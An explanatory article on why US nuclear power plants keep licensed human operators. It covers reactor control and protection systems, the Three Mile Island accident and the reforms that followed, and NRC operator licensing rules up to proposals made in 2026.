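# Why nuclear power plant control rooms kept licensed human operators

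## What a reactor crew does and what already runs automatically

A nuclear power plant makes electricity from the heat of splitting uranium atoms. A small crew runs the plant from a control room day and night. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both the plant and the people who operate its controls. Much of the plant runs automatically, including the equipment that shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling. Canada's CANDU reactors have run largely under computer control since the 1970s. By 1988, machines already performed most of the tasks in a nuclear plant, according to *The human factor in nuclear power plant operation*, published that year by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Yet every commercial plant still keeps licensed operators on shift. The reasons depend partly on what operators do and which of their tasks a machine could have taken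 over.

### Making heat and stopping it

Most reactors burn uranium-235. A nucleus that absorbs a neutron splits about 80% of the time, according to the NRC's basic training text *The Fission Process and Heat Production*. Each split releases heat and two or three new neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. When each fission leads on average to exactly one more, power is steady and engineers call the reactor "critical".

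Operators change the balance by adding or removing material that absorbs neutrons. Pushing control rods into the core lowers power, and pulling them out raises it. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type in the United States, the crew can also change the amount of boron dissolved in the cooling water.

That water carries heat away from the fuel and slows the neutrons, which makes uranium-235 more likely to absorb them. This gives the reactor some stability of its own. If the water gets hotter, it becomes less dense and slows neutrons less well, so more of them leak out of the core and power tends to fall before any person or machine acts. The water stays under high pressure and passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, sets the pressure.

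To stop the chain reaction quickly, the plant drops all its control rods at once. This is called a scram, or reactor trip, and takes two to four seconds. The fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep producing heat, called decay heat, so water has to keep flowing past the fuel long after shutdown. The metal cladding around the fuel is normally at about 650°F (340°C) and can be damaged above 1,800°F (980°C). Reactor accidents are difficult largely because operators can't switch off decay heat.

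### Control system and protection system

Two automatic systems act on the reactor. The control system keeps power, temperature and pressure near their set values during normal operation. The protection system intervenes only when a measurement passes a safety limit.

In a plant designed by Westinghouse, a major US supplier, the rod control system automatically infers the turbine's load from steam pressure and calculates what the average coolant temperature should be at that load. It steps the rods out if the coolant is too cool and in if it is too warm, and moves them faster when the error is larger, according to the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*. Other automatic systems hold the pressurizer's pressure with heaters and sprays, and keep the steam generators filled.

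When the grid's dispatcher asks for more electricity, an operator selects a loading rate and presses a button. The turbine valves open, the steam generators draw more heat out of the coolant, and the control rods withdraw in response. The rods can add only a little power, because plants run with them almost fully withdrawn. For a sustained rise, the crew has to dilute the boron in the coolant, a slow process that in practice limits sustained changes to 1% or 2% a minute.

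Some plants do not use all the automation their designers supplied. Reactors by Babcock & Wilcox, another US supplier, came with a setting that would have let the grid dispatcher's signal set the plant's output directly, but an NRC lesson plan marks it "not used". The rods at the Salem plant in New Jersey may no longer withdraw automatically, according to *Control Rod Drive*, a set of unofficial study notes that cites the plant's safety report. Boiling water reactors, the other US type, are different too. The *PBAPS UFSAR* (2019), the safety report for Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, calls the equipment that moves the rods the "reactor manual control system".

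The protection system shuts down the reactor without operator approval when enough of its measurement channels reach a set limit. In a Westinghouse plant, for example, normal pressure is 2,235 pounds per square inch and the high-pressure limit for a shutdown is 2,385. Four channels measure the pressure, each with its own sensor and power supply. In each channel, an electronic switch turns off when the reading reaches the limit. Once any two of the four switches have turned off, logic circuits open the breakers that feed the rod drives, the magnets holding the rods lose power, and the rods fall into the core under their own weight. There are 40 to 60 rod assemblies, according to the *Westinghouse RPS System Description*. Two independent sets of logic circuits each have their own breaker, and either breaker alone can cut power to the magnets. The same equipment starts the emergency cooling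 systems if an accident occurs, also without operator approval.

The rods fall when power is lost, so the most likely failure, a dead power supply, pushes the plant towards shutdown. Designers also separated the protection system from the control system. Control equipment uses some measurements from the protection channels, but receives them through isolating amplifiers. These pass signals in only one direction, so a short circuit on the control side cannot disable the scram, according to the same NRC manual.

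The crew can also scram the reactor by hand. If the automatic signal fails, operators can cut power to the rod drives or drive the rods in with the control system. According to the NRC, cutting the power gets around a fault in the sensors, logic or breakers but does not help if too few rods drop.

### Startup, mostly by hand

The crew does the most manual work during startup. Even the abbreviated startup procedure that the NRC gives trainees for a Westinghouse plant has 57 numbered steps.

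Startup begins with permission from the operations supervisor. Operators heat the pressurizer until a steam bubble forms, start the coolant pumps one at a time, and let the pumps and decay heat warm the water by about 50°F an hour until it reaches 557°F (292°C). Before each change of operating mode, they work through checklists covering pumps, valves, water supplies, electrical power and instruments. Much of this work is line-up, the industry's term for confirming that each valve and breaker is in the position the next stage requires.

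The crew then calculates how much boron the water should contain for the reactor to go critical with the rods at a chosen height, announces the startup over the loudspeakers, and withdraws the control rods under manual control. The exact moment of criticality is hard to identify, so operators declare the reactor critical once the neutron count rises steadily while the rods are still. If that happens with the rods too low in the core, they reinsert all the control rods, recalculate, add boron and start again.

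At about 2% power the crew pauses to start a main feedwater pump, which supplies the steam generators. One operator adjusts the feedwater valves by hand while another moves the rods by hand. They have to coordinate because each one's adjustments disturb the other's readings. At about 15% reactor power the crew spins the turbine up to 1,800 revolutions a minute and connects the generator to the grid. An operator switches rod control to automatic only when the turbine carries about 15% of its full load, and the main feedwater controls are switched after that. Shutdown follows essentially the same steps in reverse.

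During startup, operators also block some automatic trips by hand as the reactor passes each threshold. These trips guard against a power surge at very low power and would stop any normal startup if left active. The NRC also warns trainees that "sloppy" pressure control at this stage can set off the protection system and start emergency injection of water into a reactor that has nothing wrong with it.

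### A quiet shift and an upset

Reactor operators in a US control room are licensed to move the controls that change the reactor's power. Senior operators are licensed to do the same and to direct the others. Each shift also has a shift technical advisor, who has engineering training and advises the crew when something abnormal happens. Unlicensed operators walk the plant to read local gauges and turn valves that can't be operated from the control room.

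Most shifts are uneventful. *A Taxonomy of the Nuclear Plant Operator's Role*, written in the early 1980s by Kisner, Fullerton and colleagues, estimates that monitoring takes up to 36% of an operator's time and diagnosing abnormal behaviour about 10%. These figures are rough because they come from a 1979 survey that asked 381 US reactor operators to describe their own jobs. The paper also lists planning, testing equipment, isolating it for repair, keeping records and coordinating with other departments among an operator's duties. When monitoring, an operator has to judge whether a reading is true, usually by comparing it with other instruments, before acting on it.

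Routine tests can contribute to unneeded scrams. To test a protection channel, a technician often puts it into the tripped state, and where two votes out of four cause a scram, one more vote is then enough. *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues, 2012), a study for Idaho National Laboratory, examined 16 scrams that began in protection systems. Eight of them resulted from a component failure that coincided with such a test.

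Those 16 belong to a larger set. US plants had 383 scrams between January 2007 and July 2012, or about one per reactor every year and a half, with roughly a hundred reactors running. Quinn and colleagues identified 96 that a better system or process might have prevented. Feedwater control was the largest source, with 26. In a typical case, an electronic part fails and the water level in a steam generator drifts. An operator switches the valve to manual and tries to steady the level. Then either the level passes its limit and the protection system scrams the reactor, or the crew scrams it first. Operators had taken manual control of a normally automatic system in 41 of the 96 cases, and in 40 the scram itself was manual.

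Quinn and colleagues searched reports of scrams, so their count of 41 excludes cases where an operator took over a valve and kept the plant running. The count therefore doesn't measure how often manual control fails.

Sometimes the crew's task is to overrule the automation. If rods begin to move for no apparent reason, the operator switches them to manual, checks that they have stopped, and scrams the reactor if they have not. (These steps come from *AB.ROD-0003 — Continuous Rod Motion*, another page of unofficial study notes, but they illustrate the general pattern well.)

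After a serious upset, the crew follows written emergency procedures. In the set that Kisner and colleagues studied, operators first check about twenty key measurements for a pattern. Next they make sure the core cooling systems are working, even if no one yet knows what went wrong. They then work out which kind of accident they have, such as a leak of reactor coolant or a broken steam generator tube, and reassess if the plant does not respond as expected. Procedures do not cover everything. During the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, an operator rewired an electrical panel to bypass dead circuit breakers and restart pumps that could cool the core, which no one had planned for.

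### Three meanings of "full automation was feasible"

People who claim that reactors could have run themselves decades ago may have quite different things in mind.

In steady operation at power, existing plants are close to running automatically. Automatic loops for temperature, pressure and flow were common worldwide by the time of *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), a report by experts from eight countries for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The crew of a US plant still had to enter load changes, adjust boron, run tests and deal with faults.

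The typical US plant relied on people for startup and shutdown, but the technology to automate these sequences existed, and the IAEA found that many plants had done so. It also saw reasons not to automate them. Plants that run at full power for months seldom change mode, so they get less use from automatic sequencing, and some designers deliberately left tasks to operators so that they would keep their skills.

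The claim is most doubtful for accidents, and even there it is half true, because the opening response, the scram and the start of emergency equipment, was fully automatic in almost all countries. Automation is less reliable later, if events depart from what the designers analysed. An automatic system depends on prior knowledge of how the plant behaves, and in a severe accident that knowledge may be wrong. The IAEA called the flexible human operator "indispensable" in such conditions. Kisner and colleagues had reached much the same view a decade earlier, and expected it to hold until computers could solve problems that nobody had defined in advance. Both were engineers' judgements about the machines of their day, so they are much stronger evidence about whether an unattended reactor was sensible in 1981 or 1992 than about whether it is now.

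There are four competing explanations for why the crews stayed. People may be needed for events that nobody foresaw. Tradition and law may have kept the crews in place. Utilities may have stood to gain too little money from replacing them. Regulators and engineers may have distrusted the software that would have taken over.

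## Three Mile Island and the changes that followed

On 28 March 1979, licensed operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania turned down emergency cooling that had started automatically, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Over the following decade, the NRC and the utilities rebuilt training, instruments and procedures to support the operators, and automated only a few more tasks. They did this even though the accident could be seen as a reason to take people out of the control room, since the crew had overridden a correct automatic response.

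### The first eight minutes

TMI-2 was a Babcock & Wilcox pressurized water reactor running at 97% power. Four licensed men were responsible for it that night: operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, their foreman Fred Scheimann, and shift supervisor William Zewe. Scheimann was out in the plant, overseeing work on a clogged pipe in the equipment that purifies feedwater. Water had probably leaked into the compressed-air system that controls this equipment's valves, as it had at least twice before. The valves closed, and at 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped.

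The turbine shut down automatically two seconds later. With no feedwater to carry heat away, the reactor coolant grew hotter and expanded, and its pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 above normal. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let steam out. Eight seconds into the accident, the protection system scrammed the reactor. Three emergency feedwater pumps also started automatically, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve on each emergency line was shut. An operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two lights that showed the closed valves. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other.

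The relief valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. Its lamp on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving electric power to hold it open, not its actual position. When the power went off, the lamp changed, and the operators thought the valve had closed. Over the next 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, more than a third of the water in the system.

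The crew judged how much water the system held from the level in the pressurizer. That usually works, but here the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so the level rose while the system was losing water. Pressure kept falling, and at two minutes the protection system started two emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons a minute.

Frederick watched the level climb and concluded that the pumps were putting in too much water. About two and a half minutes after they started, he stopped one and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. His training had taught him never to let the system "go solid", which means letting the pressurizer fill completely, because without a cushion of steam the pressure becomes hard to control. But the pressure was falling while the coolant temperature stayed steady, which was a sign of a leak. In a leak, he needed to leave the pumps on.

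Five and a half minutes into the accident, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed more water into the pressurizer, raising its level further, and the operators started draining coolant from the system. At eight minutes Faust found the closed feedwater valves and opened them. The delay in feedwater did little harm in itself, but it had distracted the crew from the leak.

### Two hours of misread signs

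About a hundred alarms went off within minutes. Faust later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave him no useful information. Several readings pointed to an open relief valve or boiling in the core, and the crew had explanations for some of these readings but not others.

| Time | What the crew could see | What caused it | How the crew took it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
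| From the first minutes | Drain pipe below the relief valve at up to 285°F | Coolant escaping through the valve | A small leak they already knew about, and heat left over from the valve's first opening |
| 4:11 | High water in the sump of the containment building | Coolant from the relief valve overflowing its drain tank | Water of unknown origin |
| 4:20 | Neutron count higher than normal | Steam displacing water in the core | No one recognized it |
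| Shortly after 5:00 | Reactor coolant pumps shaking violently | Pumps moving steam as well as water | A threat to the pumps and piping |

The pipe temperature was the best clue that the relief valve was open, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign. But the valve, or one near it, had been leaking slightly for some time, and Zewe remembered readings close to 200°F on ordinary days.

To protect the coolant pumps, the crew shut down two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which ended the forced flow of water through the core. The water level then fell below the top of the core, and the fuel cladding grew hot enough to react with steam and produce hydrogen.

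George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, had reached the control room at about 4:45. He had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure. Soon after 6:00 he joined a telephone call in which Babcock & Wilcox's site representative asked whether the block valve, a backup that closes off the same line, was shut. Someone went to check, and the answer was that it was shut.

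The operators closed the block valve at 6:22, 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. It is uncertain who thought of closing it. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, and also that he and the others could think of nothing else to try. Nobody turned the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour. By about 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core stood above the water, and parts of it reached 3,500 to 4,000°F, about twice the temperature at which cladding can be damaged. The containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside.

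### The warning from Davis-Besse

Much the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier. In September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, also a Babcock & Wilcox design, lost feedwater, and its relief valve stuck open. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back emergency injection. They were luckier than the crew at Three Mile Island because the reactor was at only 9% power, which left far less decay heat to remove, and because someone realized after about twenty minutes that the relief valve was open and closed the block valve.

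Two Babcock & Wilcox engineers, Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn, saw what the event could have led to at full power. They wrote memos asking the company to tell its customers not to stop injection just because the pressurizer looked full. The memos stalled inside the company, partly because a colleague worried about filling the system completely with water, and the instruction had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island by March 1979. The NRC also knew about the event and did not pass the lesson on.

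It is difficult to blame the 1979 accident on a weak crew, because a crew at Davis-Besse, a plant with similar equipment run by another utility, had misread the same instruments in the same way.

### What the inquiries concluded

President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not failed, but it did not mainly blame the four men in the control room. According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing History (1954–1994)*, the commission called their training "greatly deficient" and the NRC's training standards "shallow", and faulted both the industry and the NRC for playing down the human side of reactor safety. It also criticized unclear procedures and a control room poorly suited to an emergency, where some important gauges were out of the operators' sight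 and there was no way to silence unimportant alarms.

The NRC commissioned a second inquiry from an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, who reported in January 1980. He reached similar conclusions about the operators' preparation but went further on organization, concluding that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were in management rather than hardware. Utilities ran plants without enough technical expertise to support the crew, and neither they nor the NRC had a reliable way to learn from events like the one at Davis-Besse.

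Some critics think both inquiries were too gentle. In *TMI Lessons*, the blogger Jack Devanney calls them products of the establishment that did not press hard on who was accountable for the accident, although he accepts that they got the facts right.

### Why the operators stayed

Neither inquiry recommended removing the operators. The Kemeny Commission wanted more computers in the control room to show operators the key measurements clearly and warn them of trouble. The NRC also assumed that operators would stay. According to its *Task I.A*, the staffing reforms were meant to make shift crews more capable, because complex upsets place high demands on the people in the control room.

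Locking operators out of the emergency injection pumps for the first hour would have saved TMI-2, but the same lockout could cause an accident at other times. Emergency injection also starts when there is no leak, for example when a reactor cools too quickly after a scram and its water shrinks. Pumps that nobody could turn down would then fill the system and force water out through the relief valve, which might stick open and cause the kind of accident they were meant to control. A person or a machine therefore has to distinguish leaks from these other cases. The automatic equipment at Three Mile Island could not have fully done so either. It could not detect that the relief valve was stuck open, and it could not open the feedwater valves that someone had left shut.

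The inquiries had also found causes that looked fixable, such as an indicator lamp and training that misled operators. Correcting these was faster than redesigning the automation of some seventy operating reactors, and in 1979 few engineers would have trusted a computer to diagnose an accident.

The NRC did require some new automation. Emergency feedwater had to start automatically at plants where operators had started it by hand. Babcock & Wilcox reactors gained an automatic scram triggered by the loss of feedwater itself rather than by the rise in pressure that followed. Their owners also reset the pressure limits so that a scram would normally come before the relief valve opened.

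The NRC also asked utilities to consider two other kinds of automatic equipment, one to close the block valve when pressure fell after a relief valve had opened, and one to stop the reactor coolant pumps during a leak. It generally accepted operator action instead. Either device could do harm in some circumstances. A crew that has lost all feedwater may need the relief valve open to remove heat, and the coolant pumps are useful in many upsets that at first look like a leak.

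### The action plan and the control room

A task force of NRC staff published its first recommendations, *Status Report and Short Term Recommendations*, in July 1979, with separate lists for design and operations. Its *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979) followed in October and proposed changes to several basic parts of US safety policy. In May 1980 the NRC combined these and other proposals into one action plan, NUREG-0660. In November it published NUREG-0737, which listed the items it had approved for plants to carry out.

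The plan's opening tasks, listed in the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, cover the areas where the NRC saw the problem: operating personnel, their training and licensing, simulators, support staff, procedures, control-room design, and the sharing of operating experience. The plan also called for an indicator driven by the relief valve itself and a meter showing how far the coolant is from boiling, both of which would have helped during the accident.

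The control-room work was meant to improve the information operators receive, according to the NRC's *Task I.D*. Each utility had to review its control room under guidelines the NRC published in 1981 as NUREG-0700. Reviewers listed the tasks an operator performs in an emergency, checked whether the panels had the instruments and controls for each one, and compared the room with standards for such things as labels, colours, reach and alarms. They recorded each mismatch as a "human engineering discrepancy", ranked it by importance to safety, and decided what to do about it. Plants dealt with many discrepancies cheaply, with paint, new labels and lines drawn around related controls, but moving an instrument or rebuilding an alarm system cost much more.

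The action plan also required a new screen, the safety parameter display. Operators at TMI-2 had to work out the state of the plant from gauges spread over a long panel. The display was to collect a small set of measurements in one place and show whether five things were under control: the chain reaction, core cooling, the integrity of the coolant system, radioactivity, and conditions in the containment building. It could not control the plant, and because the NRC did not require it to meet the standards for safety equipment, crews also had to train to work without it. Utilities were slow to meet the requirements for the displays, and in 1989, ten years after the accident, the NRC was still asking them to certify that they had.

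### Procedures that begin with symptoms

Before the accident, emergency procedures were mostly organized by event. A crew decided whether it had a leak, a broken steam line or an ordinary scram, and then opened the procedure for that event. A crew with the wrong diagnosis therefore followed the wrong instructions. The operators at TMI-2 believed they had no leak because the pressurizer level was high, so they did not use the leak procedure.

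Under the action plan, reactor suppliers and utilities wrote procedures based on symptoms. Following these, operators first check a few conditions that keep the core safe whatever has happened, and restore any that are missing. They can look for the cause afterwards.

The margin to boiling is a good example. At TMI-2's normal pressure of about 2,155 pounds per square inch, water boils at roughly 650°F, so coolant at 580°F is about 70°F below its boiling point and can carry heat away from the fuel as a liquid. If the pressure falls to about 1,300 pounds per square inch, the boiling point falls to around 580°F and the margin is gone, even though the coolant is no hotter.

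Under a symptom-based procedure for a Babcock & Wilcox plant, an operator who sees that the margin is too small starts full emergency injection, stops the reactor coolant pumps, and closes the valves through which coolant may be escaping, including the block valve. The operator may reduce injection only after the margin has returned, even if the pressurizer level is high.

The crew at TMI-2 had no margin left after five and a half minutes. With this procedure, they would have kept the pumps on and closed the block valve without having to work out that the relief valve was stuck open.

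A computer could carry out a rule this simple, since it can calculate a boiling margin and start a pump, and the protection system already does similar things. The procedures made much of the early response possible without a diagnosis, which weakened one argument for keeping operators, that only a human could diagnose an unfamiliar accident. People still had to decide whether to trust a thermometer reading, what to do when two conditions called for opposite actions, and how to get a failed pump running.

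### Training, and the fight over it

Three weeks after the accident the NRC's commissioners ordered a thorough review of operator qualifications. The staff compared reactor operators with naval reactor crews, airline pilots and merchant marine engineers, and made sixteen recommendations, most of which the commissioners accepted. The pass mark in the written examination rose from 70% to 80%, and candidates had to score at least 70% in every part. Senior operators were required to have more experience than before. By mid-1982 the NRC had also put a second senior operator and a shift technical advisor on each crew.

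Simulators became much more important after the accident. The TMI-2 crew said they had never met such a combination of events in the plant or in simulator training, so more practice would have helped only if it had included this kind of failure. The NRC had treated simulator training as optional, and in 1981 its staff proposed making it compulsory. The staff at first leaned towards requiring an exact copy of each control room, but then found that a simulator shared by several similar plants might work as well for less money.

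The commissioners could not agree on whether to require university degrees. Victor Gilinsky wanted to require them for senior operators and shift supervisors, and John Ahearne wanted to include reactor operators too. A panel of six federal personnel experts, only one of whom had worked in a nuclear plant, advised strongly against a degree requirement. They expected that few good graduates would want the job and that many who took it would leave, and they found no clear evidence from similar high-stress occupations that people with degrees did better.

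Congress lost patience and, in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, gave the NRC twelve months to issue regulations or guidance on training. In April 1983 the NRC's own auditors reported that the agency had held no requalification examinations and had renewed licences automatically to avoid a backlog. Senior NRC managers admitted to problems but thought the auditors had exaggerated them.

Early in 1984 the NRC staff finally proposed a training rule, and the industry fought it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which utilities had founded after the accident to police themselves, had its own accreditation programme. The institute's retiring president warned that a federal rule would halt most of that work. In June the commissioners voted 3–2 for experience requirements close to those the industry had suggested. According to the NRC's history, Gilinsky, who dissented, wrote that the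 episode showed that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members".

### Whether the reforms worked

No US commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since 1979. Three Mile Island came after a few hundred reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States, and more than 4,000 have followed. If the true rate had stayed at one meltdown in 500 reactor-years, there would have been about eight more. A rate based on a single accident is very rough, but the gap between eight and zero is large enough to suggest that plants became safer. How much better crews contributed is unclear from this record, because utilities also improved equipment and maintenance in the same years.

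Davis-Besse provided a more direct test in June 1985, when it lost its main feedwater again while running at 90% power. An operator trying to start emergency feedwater pressed the wrong two buttons and cut off both steam generators. Colleagues noticed quickly, but valves then failed to reopen and both emergency pumps tripped. The safety parameter display was out of order. The relief valve stuck open once more, but this time an operator promptly closed the block valve. Other operators ran down to the pumps, opened valves by hand and restored the water within about 15 minutes, with no damage to the core.

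The crew handled the valve as the reforms intended but did not fully follow the procedure. With both steam generators nearly dry, the procedure called for cooling the core directly by injecting water and letting it out through the relief valve into the containment building. That would have left a long and expensive clean-up. The shift supervisor held off because he expected feedwater to return soon, and it did.

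## How the United States licenses reactor operators

The crews at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse held individual federal licences. The requirement dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, passed before the country had a commercial power reactor. Section 107 requires the NRC to set uniform conditions for licensing operators, decide what qualifications they need, and issue the licences. The Act defines an operator as an individual who manipulates the controls of a nuclear facility.

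The Atomic Energy Act does not set the number of operators a reactor needs or require anyone to be in the control room. Those requirements come from NRC regulations, which the agency can change without new legislation.

### Who may touch the controls

The central rules are in section 50.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which sets conditions on every reactor licence. Paragraph (i) forbids a plant's owner to let anyone without an operator's or senior operator's licence manipulate the controls. *Operators' Licenses*, the text of the licensing rules on the government's eCFR website, defines "controls" as only the equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or reactivity (the balance of the chain reaction), such as the switch that moves the control rods. An unlicensed worker can open a cooling-water valve out in the plant but can't operate that switch.

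Paragraph (j) covers other equipment that can change the reactor's power indirectly, such as the turbine valves. An unlicensed person may operate it, but only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and later paragraphs set the size of the crew.

Trainees, and students at research reactors, may move the controls without a licence if a licensed operator is present and directing them. People loading or unloading fuel also need no licence if a licensed senior operator is there to direct them.

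### Why the grid can't drive the reactor

Load following means changing a plant's output to match the demand for electricity. A US plant may do this if the grid's dispatcher calls the control room and an operator enters the new load. The NRC reads section 50.54 as forbidding automatic load following, in which a signal from outside the plant changes the output directly. This is probably why Babcock & Wilcox plants did not use their dispatcher setting.

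The control rods respond when the turbine valves open, so a dispatcher who opened those valves from a distant office would be changing the reactor's power without a licence. Paragraph (j) would allow this only if a licensed operator knew of the change and agreed to it, and an operator can't realistically agree to signals that arrive every few seconds.

The NRC also allows automatic rod control, which moves the rods without an operator approving each movement. In that case, a licensed operator has chosen the load and switched the rods to automatic, so the machine is carrying out the operator's decision. The text would arguably let an operator agree in advance to a range, such as 80% to 100% of full power, and let the dispatcher's signal set the power within it, but the NRC has not read it that way. The restriction is therefore mainly about who decides how much power the reactor should make,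 rather than whether a machine may move the rods.

The NRC has been moving to a different test for new reactors. In March 2026 it finalized Part 53, a set of licensing rules that it says applicants can use for any type of reactor. The draft it published in October 2024 allowed automatic load following, without anyone consenting to each change, if something at the plant could immediately refuse a demand that threatened safe operation or that the equipment could not meet. That could be a licensed operator, the protection system or an automated control system.

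Part 53 also provides for generally licensed reactor operators, who are examined by the plant's owner instead of the NRC. On 1 May, the NRC proposed a further set of rules, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). Existing plants remain under section 50.54.

### Getting a licence

Several thousand people hold licences to operate US power reactors. Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out how operators get and keep these licences.

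A candidate can apply only through an employer, which must ask the NRC for the examination, certify that the candidate has finished its training, and show that it needs another operator. Part 55 leaves entry standards largely to the employer's training programme and does not require a degree or a minimum number of years in the industry. The NRC can approve the programme if the employer has based it on a systematic analysis of the job.

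A physician must examine the candidate and find no condition likely to cause dangerous mistakes. If the physician finds a medical problem, the NRC can still issue a conditional licence. During training the candidate must also make at least five significant changes to reactivity or power. Since 2001 trainees have been able to make all five on a simulator, so a candidate can earn a licence without ever having changed the power of the real reactor.

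The written examination for reactor operators has 75 multiple-choice questions on 14 topics, including the physics of fission, pumps, emergency procedures and radiation safety. The pass mark is 80%. Senior operators answer 25 more questions on seven further topics, including the legal limits on the plant, the choice of procedures in an emergency, and fuel handling. The employer may write, supervise and grade the examination, but the NRC must approve it first.

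The operating test has two parts, a walk through the plant and a session on a simulator. The candidate may have to prepare the reactor for startup, work out what an alarm means and respond to it, keep decay heat under control, or explain when to put the emergency plan into effect. The test also assesses how well the candidate works with a control-room team. The employer can write this test too, but is not allowed to give it.

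A candidate who fails can apply again after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

### Keeping a licence

A licence covers only the controls it specifies, at one plant or a named group of reactors. It expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the company or the company decides that the operator no longer needs it. An operator who moves to another utility therefore has to qualify again, although the NRC can waive the examinations for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant.

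eCFR lists these continuing obligations:

| Obligation | How often |
| --- | --- |
| Work shifts in a licensed position | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter |
| Pass an operating test | Every year |
| Complete a requalification programme, including a written examination | At least every two years |
| Have a medical examination | Every two years |
| Renew the licence | Every six years |

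An operator who misses the quarterly minimum keeps the licence but can't use it. To use it again, the operator must work 40 hours under supervision, tour the whole plant and take part in shift handovers.

The standard requalification programme contains 27 exercises, and operators must repeat 12 of them every year. The annual exercises include controlling feedwater by hand, loss of feedwater, and the behaviour of coolant that has reached its boiling point, a condition the crew at Three Mile Island did not recognize. Every two years, operators deal with control rods that will not move and with an automatic control system that has failed in a way that affects reactivity. A plant may replace this list with a programme based on its own analysis of the job, if the NRC approves.

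The NRC can revoke a licence for a false statement on an application, for illegal drug use, or for conduct it considers a hazard to the plant. Operators must report a felony conviction within 30 days, and wilful violations of some rules can lead to criminal penalties.

### The 1987 revision and the simulator

Much of this system dates from March 1987, when the NRC rewrote Part 55. The agency said in the Federal Register (1987) that it needed to update the rules to reflect changes made after Three Mile Island, and to decide how much licensing examinations should rely on simulators. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act had also ordered it to set simulator requirements for training, requalification and operating tests. The NRC issued the final rule about three years after the Act's deadline.

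The new rule made the "plant-referenced simulator" the standard tool for the operating test. This simulator models one specific plant, reproduces its control consoles, and lets the crew use that plant's own procedures. A generic simulator can teach operators how a pressurized water reactor behaves when it loses coolant, but not which of two neighbouring buttons starts emergency feedwater at their plant. At Davis-Besse in 1985, an operator under pressure had pressed the wrong buttons.

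The NRC did not strictly require these simulators. Several people who commented on the draft thought it would accept nothing else, but the agency replied that a utility could propose another device, the plant itself, or some combination. Others pointed out that a working reactor could not safely perform everything a simulator could, and the NRC agreed that it did not want anyone to start an upset in a real plant just for a test. A utility that used its plant would therefore still need another way to test emergencies. A copy of the control room was the simplest answer, and in practice US plants adopted it.

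The rules have since become more detailed about how closely the simulator must match the real plant. If trainees make their five required power changes on a simulator, it must model the fuel currently in the real reactor. The plant's owner must keep testing the simulator throughout its life and correct any differences found.

### Whether licensing makes better operators

Supporters of the system argue that it produces more competent crews. Critics complain that it takes years and rewards memory.

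The claim that licensing makes operators competent is hard to test because every US operator has a licence, so there is no unlicensed group to compare them with. Three Mile Island is evidence that a licence alone does not guarantee much competence, since the crew had met the licensing standards, which the Kemeny Commission found shallow. The safety record has improved since then, but this does not show that licensing works, because equipment and procedures improved along with the training.

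The written examination can fairly be criticized for testing memory. Its multiple-choice questions mostly test whether a person can recognize a correct fact, while crews in a real emergency have written procedures to consult. Operators still need to remember some things, because they may not have long to act. Frederick, an operator at Three Mile Island, had only minutes to decide what a rising pressurizer level meant. The simulator test is closer to the job and can show whether someone reads instruments correctly and listens to colleagues when several things go wrong at once.

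Examiners draw the material for both tests from analyses of the job, the plant's safety report, its procedures, and reports of past events. The tests therefore mainly cover situations that somebody has already thought of, which a designer could also program a machine to handle. The best argument for keeping people is that they can deal with events nobody foresaw, and a licence is at most indirect evidence that a particular person can do this.

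A training class for a first licence usually lasts between eighteen months and two years. Part 55 sets no minimum length, but the examinations are broad and utilities have built long programmes to prepare people for them. The rule that ties each licence to one plant adds to the burden, because a utility can't put an experienced operator from elsewhere straight on shift. The rule makes sense while control rooms differ, but it would be much harder to defend for a fleet of identical small reactors.

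### The September 2026 proposal

In September 2026 the NRC proposed changes that could affect operator licensing at both existing and new plants. The proposal, Docket NRC-2025-1138, is part of the agency's response to Executive Order 14300, which directed it to modernize its regulations. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists ten changes, including added "flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff".

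The provisions most likely to change are in Part 55. *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026), a planning list that the Health Physics Society published in April, includes Part 55 among the eight parts that the rule would affect. Part 50, which contains section 50.54, is also listed, but several of the other nine changes could be the reason. "Flexibility" could mean a change as small as more choice of simulators or as large as less examining by the NRC. None of the ten summaries mentions dropping the licence requirement or allowing automatic load following.

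Public comments on the NRC's proposal were due by 9 November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Considers Updating the Technical Rulebook for Nuclear Plant Safety*. The proposal does not change anyone's licence unless the NRC adopts it as a final rule.

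## The minimum shift crew and the shift technical advisor

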